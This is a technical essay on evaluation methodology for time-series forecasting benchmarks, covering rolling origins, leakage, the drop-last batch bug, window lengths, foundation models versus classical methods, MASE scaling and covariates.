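When a time series is split into random groups, the model trains on values from after the test point. This usually makes the task easier than forecasting, because the model is filling a gap between known values. A random split can also put every Sunday of a short daily series in the test group, leaving the model no Sundays to learn from.

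The objection is weaker for purely autoregressive models. These predict each value from a fixed number of preceding values, so the researcher can turn the series into a table with one row per time point and shuffle the rows. If the model includes enough past values, its errors in different rows are unrelated, so training on later rows provides no information about the noise in the test row. Hewamalage and colleagues report that Bergmeir and co-authors showed in 2018, in theory and in experiments, that ordinary cross-validation works in this setting.

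The method is valid only if the series is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time, or has been transformed to be so. There can be no outside covariates. The model must also capture the dependence between neighbouring values, which the researcher can check with a Ljung-Box test for correlation left in the out-of-sample errors. If correlation remains, the rows are still linked and cross-validation understates the true error. The method also doesn't suit exponential smoothing or recurrent networks, because they carry a running state through the series and can't skip the rows held out for testing.

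For series that change over time, experiments by Cerqueira and colleagues in 2020 favoured procedures that keep the time order. Hewamalage and colleagues object that those experiments used models that could not handle such changes, so the result may not apply to well-prepared models. They still recommend rolling origins unless the series is short, because the first origins would then leave too little data to train on. No way of splitting past data helps with a sudden break that happens entirely in the future.

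Benchmarks that include exponential smoothing, foundation models and covariates violate several of these conditions, so only one of the two procedures, rolling-origin evaluation, can be applied to every method.

### Growing or sliding training history, and refitting

As the origin moves, the training history can grow or slide. In the 36-month example, a growing history covers months 1–24 at the first origin and months 1–30 at the second. A sliding history of 24 months covers months 1–24 and then 7–30.

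A growing history gives the most precise estimates if the process behind the series is stable, because old data are then as good as new, but old data mislead if the process has changed. Exponential smoothing is hardly affected by the choice between a growing and a sliding history, because it gives distant values tiny weights. An autoregressive machine-learning model gives a row from ten years ago the same weight as one from last month, so sliding may help it after a change. A short sliding history can also leave a large network with too little data, while a zero-shot foundation model loses nothing as long as its context window stays full. For short series, Hewamalage and colleagues suggest a compromise of letting the history grow until it is long enough and then sliding it.

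Tashman distinguished between updating a model, which means feeding it the values released at each new origin while its parameters stay fixed, and recalibrating it, which means estimating the parameters again. Statistical software normally recalibrates, since fitting exponential smoothing to a monthly series takes very little time, while neural networks are normally only updated.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2024) follow both customs in *TFB*, a benchmark of statistical, machine-learning and deep-learning methods. They retrain methods such as ARIMA at every window but, citing running time, train the machine-learning and deep-learning methods only once. On the ETT data, training covers the first 12 months, validation the next 4 and testing the last 4. By the last test origins, a network's context window is up to date, but its parameters come from data that ended almost eight months earlier, whereas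 a statistical model refitted at the same origin has used all the data up to that point.

Refitting ARIMA more often than a neural network may be fair when methods are compared as they are ordinarily used, because a company might well refit ARIMA every night and a network twice a year. But the two methods do not get the same information, and ARIMA could win because its parameters were fitted more recently. A researcher can check this by also running ARIMA with its parameters frozen at the end of the training period. If it keeps its lead, refitting does not explain the lead.

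### Validation data and the calendar

Neural networks and tree models have settings, such as the number of layers or when to stop training, that must be chosen using data the model was not trained on. Because the test outcomes can't be used for this, the usual solution is to hold out a validation period at the end of each training span, just before the origin. *GIFT-EVAL* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) uses the last window of the training data for validation. *QUITOBENCH* (Xue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from traffic on the Alipay payment platform, reserves the last 20% of the data before the cutoff.

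Reserving a validation period leaves some methods with less training data than others. In the 36-month example, a network with a 6-month validation period estimates its parameters from months 1–18, without the most recent six months, a quarter of the available history. Automatic exponential smoothing uses all 24 months because it chooses its form with a formula that penalises complexity and needs no validation data. Retraining the network on all 24 months once its settings are fixed recovers the lost data, but leaves no held-out period for deciding when to stop training.

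Relying on one validation period can also lead to a poor choice of settings. Ait Yahia and colleagues fitted a linear model to daily exchange rates and used a validation period to choose how strongly to shrink its coefficients. When they widened the range of allowed shrinkage, the error at a horizon of 720 days rose from 0.916 to 1.10, because the value that did best in the validation period did badly in the test period. Repeating the last observed exchange rate gave an error of 0.810. Using several validation windows would reduce this risk but take more computation. *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* compares eight models on 14 datasets, and its searches over settings required training about 5,000 networks. Repeating such a search at 20 origins would require training about 100,000.

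Hiding everything after a series' own forecast origin is enough for a local model, but a global model can still learn about the future from other series. If one shop's training history runs to the end of 2020 and another's forecast origin is December 2019, the model can learn about the pandemic from the first shop and use it to forecast the second. This kind of leak can easily happen in the M3 and M4 competitions, where the series are not aligned in calendar time. To prevent it, all series need a single calendar cutoff that moves whenever the origin rolls.

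Xue and colleagues apply such a cutoff at 28 July 2023 for both their hourly and their ten-minute series, so a model cannot learn about one series' test period from another series' training data. But the data end on 19 August 2023, which leaves a test period of only 23 days. The test includes more than a thousand series, but they all come from one platform and cover the same few weeks of one summer, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would perform in December. Despite its many windows, the test has the same weakness as a single origin. A later end date or several calendar cutoffs would fix this, though each additional cutoff requires training the global models again.

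### Scoring the same time points

Two methods must also be scored on the same outcomes. A widely copied piece of code accidentally broke this rule for years. To save time, programs pass test windows to a neural network in batches of, say, 32. If the last batch has fewer than 32 windows, an option called "drop last" discards it. This is harmless in training, but in testing it removes the latest windows from the score, and the number removed depends on the batch size.

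Qiu and colleagues measured the effect on ETTh2, one of the hourly ETT datasets, at a horizon of 336 hours. The 2,880 test hours give 2,545 windows. They scored two Transformer networks, PatchTST and FEDformer, and a simple linear model, DLinear, with the option switched on.

| Batch size | Windows dropped | PatchTST | FEDformer | DLinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.420 | 0.412 | 0.487 |
| 32 | 17 | 0.414 | 0.408 | 0.483 |
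| 64 | 49 | 0.400 | 0.402 | 0.473 |
| 128 | 113 | 0.375 | 0.392 | 0.454 |
| 512 | 497 | 0.348 | 0.374 | 0.425 |

FEDformer is more accurate than PatchTST when all test windows are scored, but less accurate at batch sizes of 64 or more. Raising the batch size from 1 to 512 lowers PatchTST's error by 17% and FEDformer's by 9%. If the trained model was the same in every run, PatchTST's average error on the 497 dropped windows was about 0.72, roughly twice its error on the rest. The end of the test period was evidently harder to forecast, especially for PatchTST.

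The distortion is worst when researchers copy scores from other papers. A researcher who ran PatchTST with a batch size of 512 and took FEDformer's score from a paper that dropped no test data would report a 15% lower error for PatchTST than for FEDformer, although PatchTST is 2% worse on the full test set.

The error persisted after it was reported. Ait Yahia and colleagues trace it to the code of Informer, an early Transformer model for forecasting. In September 2026 they checked the official code of 16 later models and found that six still discarded the last test batch by default, though one of them predates the bug report. The six include xPatch, whose developers kept the option on purpose so that their results would match published baselines, and report corrected results separately. A seventh model has the option switched on but loses nothing because it tests with a batch size of 1.

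Crashes and time limits can cause the same mismatch for whole tasks. If a model fails on the hardest datasets and the average leaves them out, failing improves its score. Shchur and colleagues therefore give a failed model the seasonal naive forecast's error on that task, so every model has a score on all 100 tasks. A model may also need a longer context than the first origins can supply. The evaluation should then either drop those origins for every method or run the model with the shorter history available.

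### Window rules in current benchmarks

Benchmarks differ widely in how many windows they use.

| Benchmark | Rule |
|---|---|
| fev-bench | at most 20 windows if a dataset has under 10 series, at most 10 if it has 10 to 2,000, and a single window above that |
| GIFT-Eval | windows without overlap in the last 10% of each dataset, at most 20 |
| QuitoBench | a step of one through the whole test period |
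| Common long-horizon datasets (ETT, Electricity, Traffic) | a step of one through the last fifth of the data |

The fev-bench rule assigns fewer origins to datasets with more series. A dataset with five series needs many origins to give a stable average, whereas one with 5,000 series gives thousands of errors from a single origin, and each additional origin takes a lot of compute. Shchur and colleagues also require at least $2H+1$ past values before the first window. The largest datasets are still evaluated from one fixed origin. This is a weakness because thousands of errors from one date average out what is peculiar to each series, but not what the series have in common, such as a heatwave or a national holiday.

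GIFT-Eval's windows don't overlap, so each outcome counts once, but fewer windows fit as the horizon grows. Aksu and colleagues set the medium and long horizons at 10 and 15 times the short one. A test portion of 1,000 hours fits 20 windows at a horizon of 48 hours, two at 480 and one at 720. The long-horizon scores are therefore based on far fewer forecast origins than the short-horizon ones, although the leaderboard weights each configuration equally.

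Xue and colleagues present their step of one as an advantage over such sparse schemes. It yields about 16 million predictions per model, ten to a hundred times as many as sparse schemes would, and they argue that this makes each series' average error much more stable. The number of windows is

$$W(H)=T_{\text{test}}-H+1$$

with $T_{\text{test}}$ the length of the test period. For an hourly series, with 552 test values, this gives 505 windows at a horizon of 48. (For a ten-minute series it gives 3,265, although the paper puts the maximum at 1,489.) At the longest horizon, 512, an hourly series has 41 windows, and the first and the last of them share 472 of their 512 outcomes. These 41 windows amount to little more than one. The argument for stability is reasonable at short horizons, where the test period contains many separate stretches, and has almost no force at the longest.

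None of the three rules is best for every purpose. They make a model's "average error" mean different things on different leaderboards, and they make the number of predictions a poor guide to how much evidence supports a ranking.

### Uncertainty across tasks

A benchmark's overall ranking averages over tasks as well as windows, and it might change with a different set of tasks. Shchur and colleagues use a bootstrap to measure this uncertainty. They first average each model's errors over the windows in each task, which gives a table with one row per task and one column per model. They then draw 100 rows at random with replacement, so some tasks repeat and others are left out, and compute one model's win rate and skill score against another. They repeat this 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results for each metric as its confidence interval.

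The bootstrap is paired, so each resample includes both models' errors on a task or neither. Tasks that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. Separate intervals for each model's score would include this shared variation and could overlap even if one model beat the other on nearly every task.

The intervals are wide. If one model beats another on 60 of 100 tasks, the interval for its win rate runs from about 50% to 70%. With 12 wins out of 20 tasks, it runs from about 40% to 80%. In Shchur and colleagues' results, Chronos-2 is clearly ahead of all other models for quantile forecasts. TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 follow with skill scores of 42.6% and 42.2%, which are too close to show which model is better. For point forecasts, TimesFM-2.5 scores slightly higher, with 30.2% against 30.0% for TiRex.

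Averaging over windows first keeps overlapping windows from inflating the evidence, because each task then counts as one row however many windows it has. Overlapping tasks can still inflate it. Aksu and colleagues built GIFT-Eval's 97 configurations from 23 datasets, many of which appear at several horizons or frequencies. Resampling those 97 rows as if they were unrelated would make the intervals too narrow. For this reason, Shchur and colleagues avoided repeating a dataset at different horizons in fev-bench, whose 100 tasks come from 96 datasets. The bootstrap still treats the tasks as a random sample of forecasting problems, which no collection of public datasets is. As a partial check, Shchur and colleagues gave every domain equal total weight, then did the same for every frequency group, and the ranking hardly changed.

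### Choosing the split as a hidden search

Someone has to choose the first origin, and there is no agreed rule for it. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, worked out what happens if researchers try several. They considered a simple regression and a larger one with additional predictors, re-estimated on a growing history and compared by squared error. Let $\rho$ be the share of the data set aside for the first estimation, and $p(\rho)$ the resulting p-value, the probability of a gain at least this large if the additional predictors are worthless. A researcher who tries every split and reports the best one reports

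$$p_{\min}=\min_{0.1\,\le\,\rho\,\le\,0.9}p(\rho)$$

With one useless predictor, the p-value falls below 5% about 15% of the time, three times as often as it should. More predictors raise the rate further. To bring the true error rate back to 5%, the researcher would have to require a p-value of 1% or less.

Trying several split dates is most likely to produce a false positive when the dates are late in the sample. Searching only between 80% and 90% of the sample gives a false positive more than 10% of the time, because a few lucky forecasts can easily dominate a short test period. Hansen and Timmermann quote a well-known textbook that tells readers to pick a date near the end of the sample. Following that advice is risky unless the reader picks one date and keeps to it. Early splits also give the best chance of detecting a real difference, because they leave a long test period.

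However, an early first origin also biases the comparison, because it leaves little training history, which hurts methods with many parameters but doesn't affect zero-shot models. In the 36-month example, moving the first origin from month 24 to month 12 would double the number of test months but leave a model with yearly seasonality only one year to learn from.

If a hundred groups each use one split and only the successful ones publish, the published results amount to a search over splits, even though no individual cheated. In exchange-rate forecasting, the amount of data used for estimation varies widely. Rossi and Inoue list studies that estimated their models on 93, 120 or 216 months of data, or on 42, 45, 59 or 104 quarters, mostly without reporting any alternative. Rossi and Inoue's tests compute the test statistic for every estimation window length between 15% and 85% of the sample,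 then compare either the largest value or the average with critical values that allow for the search.

Besides guarding against false differences, the correction can reveal real ones that a single arbitrary choice of window would hide. When Rossi and Inoue applied it to economic models of exchange rates, they found stronger evidence that these models improve on a random walk. In several cases the gains appeared with short estimation windows, plausibly because the relationships kept changing. A researcher who had used only one long window would have missed them.

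Researchers have even more room to favor a model when choosing datasets than when choosing dates. They often test on a few datasets, or on part of a large one, and compare with a handful of unevenly tuned baselines. In one experiment, picking four suitable datasets could make 46% of the models look best. A new model's win on four datasets is therefore weak evidence, even if every origin, refit and batch was handled correctly. Fixed collections such as fev-bench set the datasets and origins, but submitters still make other choices, including how much of each series' past the model reads.

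## How much history each method sees

"The model used 96 hours of history" can refer to the whole record available at the forecast origin, the training history or the context window. These lengths can differ greatly. In the hourly ETT data, for example, 16 months of values (11,520 hours) precede the first test origin. The table shows how much of that record four methods would use.

| Method | Values used to fit parameters | Values read to make a forecast |
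|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive, daily season | none | 24 |
| Automatic ARIMA, refitted at each origin | 11,520 | 11,520 |
| Neural network with a 96-hour window | 8,640 from each series | 96 |
| Zero-shot foundation model with a 512-hour window | none from this dataset | 512 |

The network forecasts from less than 1% of the record, but it was trained on a full year of the same series. Cutting both models' input windows to 24 hours would therefore remove nearly all of the foundation model's information about the series, while the network would keep what it learned in training, such as how far load falls at night.

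Foundation models also differ in how much history they accept as input. *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (Za'ter and Hodge, 2026) lists context lengths from 256 steps for Tiny Time Mixer to 1,024 for Chronos-Bolt. At the five-minute resolution of the paper's Texas grid data, 256 steps cover about 21 hours, so Tiny Time Mixer's input does not include the same time on the previous day. TimesFM-3 accepts up to 15,360 steps, 60 times as many as Tiny Time Mixer.

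### How 96 steps became customary

The custom of using a fixed 96-step window comes from research on long-horizon forecasting with Transformers, the neural networks also used in language models. *Simple Feedfoward Neural Networks are Almost All You Need for Time Series* (Sun, Wu and Boning, 2025) traces it to *Informer* (2020), the paper that defined the task. But *Informer*'s appendix describes a search over input lengths from 24 to 720 steps, so the fixed value must have come later. Informer's test protocol led to a long line of Transformer models, beginning with *Autoformer* (2021) and FEDformer. By the time *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (Nie, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) introduced PatchTST, 96 steps was the default window for such models.

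Researchers had practical reasons to use short windows. Standard attention, the main operation in a Transformer, compares every time step with every other, so going from 96 to 336 steps multiplies the comparisons by about twelve. Nie and colleagues also say that the earlier Transformers overfit easily on long windows. The simple linear model DLinear tends to underfit, and its default window was 336 steps.

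For hourly data, however, 96 steps cover only four days. *SutraNets* (Bergsma, Zeyl and Guo, 2023) calls this a serious limitation because the standard electricity and traffic datasets have strong weekly patterns. Its recurrent networks read 2,016 hours, or twelve weeks. Nie and colleagues measured the effect of window length by training PatchTST with six different lengths. The table gives PatchTST's mean squared error on three hourly datasets at a horizon of 96 hours.

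| Window in hours | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 | 336 | 720 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.766 | 0.671 | 0.477 | 0.401 | 0.367 | 0.365 |
| Electricity | 0.268 | 0.225 | 0.174 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| ETTh1 | 0.464 | 0.410 | 0.393 | 0.382 | 0.375 | 0.376 |

With a window of 96 hours instead of 336, the error is 30% higher on Traffic and 34% higher on Electricity, but only 5% higher on ETTh1. Much of the improvement on Traffic and Electricity comes from extending the window from 96 to 192 hours, probably because the longer window includes the same days of the previous week. A longer window can also increase the error. On weekly influenza data, PatchTST's error at a 24-week horizon was 1.281 with a 48-week window and 1.522 with a 104-week window.

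### Should each model have its own window?

Sun and colleagues argue that a fixed window is unfair. In practice, a forecaster has the whole record and can give a model as much of it as the model can use. The best window length also differs between models, so a benchmark that fixes it at 96 steps may favor the model that performs best with too little input. The papers on iTransformer and DUET, two later neural networks, still reported results at 96 steps.

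Window length can change which method wins a comparison. For example, suppose the task is to forecast one step ahead in a series that endlessly repeats an arbitrary pattern of 100 values. With a window of at least 100 steps, a linear rule that copies the value from 100 steps earlier is always right. With a window of 96 steps, that value is outside the window, and for most patterns no linear rule is exact. A flexible network trained on many cycles can still forecast well, because the 96 values identify the position in the pattern and the network has learned which value comes next. The network would therefore win at 96 steps, even though the linear rule is perfect with four more. A zero-shot model with a 96-step window could only guess, because the next value appears nowhere in its input.

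Sun and colleagues themselves use a sine wave with a period of 100 and suggest that a non-linear model might beat a linear one if both read only three values. That example doesn't work, because a pure sine wave satisfies

$$x_{t+1}=2\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi}{100}\right)x_t-x_{t-1}$$

so a linear rule continues it exactly from two past values. The argument itself survives with the arbitrary pattern.

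One objection to separate windows is that long ones are often unavailable. Xue and colleagues found that half the series in GIFT-Eval have fewer than 200 values. A fixed window is also a reasonable way to test which model forecasts best from the same recent values, but it doesn't equalise the information, because the trained models also have their training history. When the record is long, the case for separate windows is strong, provided the researcher chooses them without looking at the test outcomes.

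In the best-known attempt at a fairer comparison, Nie and colleagues re-ran FEDformer, Autoformer and Informer with windows of 24, 48, 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps. To avoid underestimating these baselines, they kept the best of the six results for each dataset and horizon. They don't mention using validation data for this choice, so they probably compared test errors. If so, this was leakage, because they used outcomes from after the forecast origin to choose a setting that a real forecaster would have to fix beforehand.

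Picking the best of several test scores makes a model look better than it is. If six windows were equally good and their test errors differed only by independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the lowest of the six would on average be about $1.27\,\sigma$ below the true error. The bias is usually smaller because errors from the same test period tend to be correlated. In the PatchTST comparison, the bias favoured the baselines, whose windows were chosen by test error, while PatchTST used preset windows of 336 or 512 steps. PatchTST's errors were still about 20% below the best Transformer results, and the bias would, if anything, understate that lead.

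The bias is more worrying when researchers also choose their own model's settings this way. Sun and colleagues say that the papers behind Informer, Autoformer, FEDformer, iTransformer and DUET all tuned settings on test data, but they do not list PatchTST. To measure the effect, they compared their own simple feedforward network with DUET and iTransformer on seven datasets and four horizons, training each model ten times. They chose every model's window once by test error and once by validation error.

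| | Window chosen on test data | Window chosen on validation data |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which the simple network was best | 19 of 28 | 24 of 28 |
| DUET's average error relative to the simple network | 1.011 | 1.028 |
| iTransformer's average error relative to the simple network | 1.101 | 1.117 |

The effect averages under two percentage points, but it changes the winner on several tasks and can be much larger in individual cases. On ETTh1 at a horizon of 720 hours, iTransformer's error rose from 0.516 to 0.733 and DUET's from 0.450 to 0.523, while the simple network's stayed at 0.436. On the solar data at 96 steps, the simple network lost its lead when its error rose from 0.154 to 0.176. The test-based scores did not reflect how hard it is to find a good window in advance, which is part of how a method performs in use.

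### A short window is not a short record

QuitoBench, the benchmark built from Alipay traffic, shows how strongly the window affects a comparison between model families. Xue and colleagues ran ten models with windows of 96, 576 and 1,024 steps. Five were neural networks they trained on the dataset, three were zero-shot foundation models (Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and TiRex), and two were statistical baselines. The table gives the mean absolute error of the first two groups and the time each window covers.

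| Window | Ten-minute series | Hourly series | Foundation models | Trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 16 hours | 4 days | 0.455 | 0.343 |
| 576 | 4 days | 24 days | 0.256 | 0.293 |
| 1,024 | 7 days | 43 days | 0.245 | 0.299 |

The trained networks do better than the foundation models with 96 steps of history but worse with 576 and 1,024. Xue and colleagues report a 24.6% lead for the networks at 96 steps and a 22.0% lead for the foundation models at 1,024. These percentages are not quite comparable, because the first is a share of the higher error and the second is a share of the lower error. As a share of the higher error, the foundation models' lead is 18%.

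They conclude that trained networks are the better choice when history is limited, but only the networks' input window was limited, not their training data. The networks trained on 11,844 values for each hourly series, about 16 months, and 2,074 values for each ten-minute series, about two weeks. A network with a 96-step window could therefore learn the daily cycle in training, while a foundation model with the same window on ten-minute data had only 16 hours of values, less than a full day.

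The 96-step result is weak evidence about a service that launched four days ago, because that service would have no 16-month record for training a network. A company that has such a record could give the foundation model a longer window. The result applies when the record is long but the input has to be short, for example because memory or response time is limited.

The choice of windows also affects the benchmark's overall ranking, which weights all three windows equally. The trained networks are slightly ahead in this ranking, with an average error of 0.312 against 0.319 for the foundation models. Without the 96-step runs, the foundation models would be clearly ahead, with 0.251 against 0.296.

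Training a foundation model on the same data would help separate the two kinds of history. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned TimesFM-2.5 on Alipay data and found that it still had a larger error than Crossformer, the best of the trained networks. But its lowest error after fine-tuning was 0.647, about twice the 0.319 of the version without fine-tuning. Unless the two figures come from different test settings, fine-tuning made the model much worse, and the experiment can't show how much the additional history helped.

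In the FETS energy benchmark, Obermeier and colleagues trained XGBoost and random forests on the full history of each target, while Chronos-2 received only a limited window. Chronos-2 was still more accurate than both, partly because it used covariates. Random forests did worse than XGBoost, with a median error of 0.696 against 0.472 for Chronos-2.

The foundation models' accuracy stopped improving beyond a certain window length, which suggests that values older than the window would have added little. Pretraining may also have given them patterns that the trees had to estimate from one series, such as the usual shape of a daily load curve. The trees lost even with the full record, but other models might make better use of it. Obermeier and colleagues cite a study of six years of hourly Belgian electricity prices in which a deep network had a percentage error of 12.3%, compared with at least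 13.7% for boosted trees. They also cite a comparison across five European electricity markets in which models trained for the task consistently beat older foundation models that ran zero-shot without covariates.

### The TimesFM-3 simulation study

Ebrahim and colleagues used simulated series so that they could change the length of the record and nothing else, which real benchmarks rarely allow. Simulation also ensured that the test data could not have been in TimesFM-3's training data. They fixed the design on 8 September 2026, before producing any forecasts. It has nine processes and four record lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 values), with 200 series for each combination, or 7,200 in total. Every method forecast the next 12 values.

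Four of the processes are ARIMA processes, one with a yearly season, and a fifth is a seasonal exponential smoothing process. For each of these five, one of the classical methods has the correct form. The other processes are a level that suddenly jumps, growth that flattens out, intermittent demand with many zeros, and a series whose volatility changes over time. The methods were TimesFM-3, automatic ARIMA, automatic exponential smoothing, Theta, the average of these three classical methods' forecasts, and the seasonal naive forecast.

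Neither family won overall. TimesFM-3 had the lowest average MASE in 16 of the 36 combinations, automatic ARIMA in 10, and the other classical methods in the remaining 10. The methods differed more in their worst results. The next table shows each method's highest ratio of MASE to that of the best method in the same combination.

| Method | Worst ratio | Where it occurred | Worst ratio without the two-season cases |
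|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.31 | seasonal ARIMA, 200 values | 1.31 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 2.22 | seasonal ARIMA, 24 values | 1.62 |
| Average of three methods | 3.00 | seasonal ARIMA, 24 values | 2.08 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 3.50 | seasonal ARIMA, 24 values | 2.72 |
| Theta | 4.69 | seasonal ARIMA, 200 values | 4.69 |
| Seasonal naive | 5.65 | flattening growth, 48 values | 5.65 |

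Several of the worst failures happened with 24 monthly values, which contain only two seasonal cycles. On data from an exponential smoothing process, automatic exponential smoothing had a MASE of 3.03, compared with 1.14 for the seasonal naive forecast and 1.15 for TimesFM-3. The right form was available to the method, but it selected a seasonal form for none of these series, and for only 8.5% of the seasonal ARIMA series. Automatic ARIMA never selected one. A seasonal model needs an estimate for each month, and the selection rule penalises models with so many parameters when there are only 24 observations. The standard R software failed in the same way, so this was not a programming error.

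When the record covered at least four cycles, the order reversed, and automatic ARIMA beat TimesFM-3 by 21–24% on the seasonal ARIMA series and by 4–12% on the seasonal exponential smoothing series. In a second set of simulations, which drew new parameters for every series, each doubling of the record shifted the error ratio by about 18% in ARIMA's favour on the seasonal ARIMA series. A longer record helped TimesFM-3 more than ARIMA on the series with a sudden jump and on intermittent demand.

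A longer record can make a method less accurate. Theta's MASE on the seasonal ARIMA series rose from 1.94 with 48 values to 4.16 with 200. The seasonal pattern of these series drifts over time, but Theta estimates one fixed pattern from the whole record, so the oldest years distort the estimate.

#### The effect of knowing the season

Only the classical methods received the seasonal period, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of record length. Ebrahim and colleagues therefore ran two further checks.

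In the first check, the classical methods treated a series as seasonal only if a statistical test found a 12-month season. The test needs at least three cycles, so every series counted as non-seasonal with only 24 values. On the seasonal ARIMA series, the seasonal naive forecast's MASE then rose from 1.09 to 4.26, and TimesFM-3, at 1.45, moved from second place to first. Automatic ARIMA stayed at 2.30 because it had not used the period even when it was given. Much of the classical methods' apparent failure on short records therefore comes from comparing them with a simple rule that relies on an analyst's knowledge of the period.

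Automatic ARIMA still outperformed TimesFM-3 on the longer seasonal ARIMA series when it had to test for seasonality. The analyst still proposes 12 as the period to test, but doesn't have to specify whether the series is seasonal.

In the second check, TimesFM-3 also received the month of the year, coded as a sine and a cosine. Its error rose in seven of eight seasonal combinations, for example from 1.124 to 1.194 with 96 values. The missing seasonal period is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for ARIMA's lead, although supplying it another way might work better.

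#### How far the results extend

TimesFM-3's small worst-case ratio does not extend to foundation models in general. Under the same conditions, the worst ratio was 2.18 for TimesFM-2.5, 2.24 for TiRex, 2.75 for Chronos-2 and 3.06 for Chronos-Bolt. TimesFM-3's ratio also depends on the horizon. When Ebrahim and colleagues extended the forecasts to 48 steps and left out the flattening-growth series, automatic ARIMA had a smaller worst ratio than TimesFM-3 over the last 24 steps (1.41 against 1.80). On the flattening-growth series with 200 values, TimesFM-3 forecast a fall to 128 by the last step, while the true level stayed near 200.

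On intermittent demand, TimesFM-3's MASE was 22% to 27% below that of the best general-purpose classical method. But about 70% of the values in these series are zero, and forecasting zero at every step gave an even lower MASE. The advantage therefore came from the error measure and would not help someone decide how much stock to hold.

To check their results on real data, Ebrahim and colleagues drew 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition and forecast 18 months ahead from up to three origins, 12 months apart. Neighbouring test periods overlap by six months, so they averaged the errors within each series before testing for differences. TimesFM-3 had a MASE of 0.914, compared with 0.923 for automatic ARIMA and 0.907 for the average of the three classical methods' forecasts. Neither difference was significant. TimesFM-3 did significantly better than exponential smoothing (0.951), Theta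 (0.970) and the seasonal naive forecast (1.280). ARIMA's large lead on long seasonal records in the simulations did not reappear, even though half of the M4 series had more than 280 training values. Few real series follow a seasonal ARIMA process as closely as the simulated ones, and TimesFM-3 may also have seen some M4 data in training.

### One MASE denominator for every window

When methods use different amounts of history, their MASE scores may not be comparable, because the MASE denominator depends on which past data go into it. Suppose two forecasters of the same monthly sales both have an average error of 6. One uses the last two years, in which sales differed from the same month a year earlier by 8 on average. The other uses ten years, for which that average is 12. If each error is divided by the average from that forecaster's own window, the scores are 0.75 and 0.50, although the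 forecasts are equally accurate. For hourly data with a weekly season, a 96-hour window gives no denominator, because it contains no two values a week apart.

The denominator must therefore be computed from the same history for every method and window length. This doesn't disadvantage a method that uses only part of that history, because the denominator is used only for scoring, not as input to the model.

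Ebrahim and colleagues followed this rule when they cut the M4 series to their last 24, 48 or 96 values and forecast the final 18 months again. All scores in the table use the denominator from the full history.

| Method | Last 24 values | Last 48 | Last 96 | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiRex | 1.027 | 0.956 | 0.949 | 0.916 |
| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.929 |
| Average of three classical methods | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.947 | 0.929 |
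| Automatic ARIMA | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.979 | 0.939 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 | 1.306 |

The seasonal naive forecast uses only the last 12 values, so its forecasts and score are the same in every column. With a new denominator for each history length, its score would have changed even though its forecasts did not, and changes in the other rows would have reflected both the new denominator and the effect of having more data.

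With 24 values of history, the foundation models TiRex and TimesFM-3 have lower errors than the classical methods, though Ebrahim and colleagues did not test whether the difference is significant. With 48 values, the average of the classical methods is about as accurate as the foundation models. Using the full history instead of 24 values reduces automatic ARIMA's error by 20% and TimesFM-3's by 11%.

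On QuitoBench, the foundation models did worst with the least input. This result and the M4 result seem opposed, but they are compatible because the two tests shortened different things. Cutting the M4 series shortened the whole record, so the classical methods had only 24 values to estimate their parameters from. The 96-step runs on QuitoBench shortened only the input window, and the networks kept everything they had learned from the earlier data.

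## Covariates, and methods that cannot use them

If a shop plans promotions for January and March, a forecaster cannot learn this from past sales, however long the record. That information has to come from a covariate, and many forecasting methods cannot take covariates as input. When a benchmark ranks these methods alongside ones that can, the ranking depends partly on how many tasks include useful covariates.

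### Three kinds of covariate

fev-bench includes daily sales from 1,115 stores of the drugstore chain Rossmann, and these data contain all three kinds.

| Kind | Example for a store | What the forecaster has at origin $T$ |
|---|---|---|
| Static | location or store format | one value that never changes |
| Past-only | footfall (number of customers) | values up to $T$ |
| Known-future | planned promotions | values up to $T+H$ |

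The documentation for the benchmark's software, AutoGluon's *05 add your model*, lists opening days, promotions, school holidays and state holidays as known over the horizon, and the number of customers as past-only. With $x$ for past-only covariates, $z$ for known-future ones and $s$ for static ones, a forecast has the form

$$\hat y_{T+h}=f_h(y_1,\dots,y_T;\;x_1,\dots,x_T;\;z_1,\dots,z_{T+H};\;s)$$

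A method that cannot use covariates has only the first group of inputs.

Footfall on a given day largely determines that day's sales, but tomorrow's footfall is unknown when the forecast is made. Past footfall helps only if it adds information about later sales that past sales do not already provide. Promotions may be less closely linked to sales and still be more useful, because they are planned ahead and therefore known for the days being forecast.

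### How each family takes them in

Regression with ARIMA errors splits the target into a part explained by the covariate and a remainder:

$$y_t=\beta_0+\beta_1 z_t+\eta_t$$

Here $z_t$ is 1 in a month with a promotion and 0 otherwise, and the remainder $\eta_t$ follows an ARIMA process. The software estimates both parts together, forecasts the remainder, and adds $\beta_1$ to the forecast for each month with a promotion. Forecasting this way requires the covariate's value in every month of the horizon, so footfall can enter only with a lag at least as long as the horizon, or through a separate forecast. A static covariate has no effect in a local model because it is constant and merges with $\beta_0$.

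For a tree model, each covariate is another column in the table. The trees can learn non-linear effects, for example that a promotion matters more in December. Static columns are useful too, because one global model covers many stores. Past-only columns are hard to use if the model forecasts one day at a time and feeds each forecast back in, because yesterday's footfall is missing from the second day onwards. AutoGluon's *Forecasting Time Series* lists the alternative of fitting a separate regression for each step of the horizon. Each regression can then use the last observed footfall.

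Many neural networks have separate inputs for future, past and static covariates. AutoGluon's *Adding a custom time series forecasting model* shows that NeuralForecast, a widely used library, takes a list of column names for each kind. The user sets these lists before training, so adding a covariate means retraining the network.

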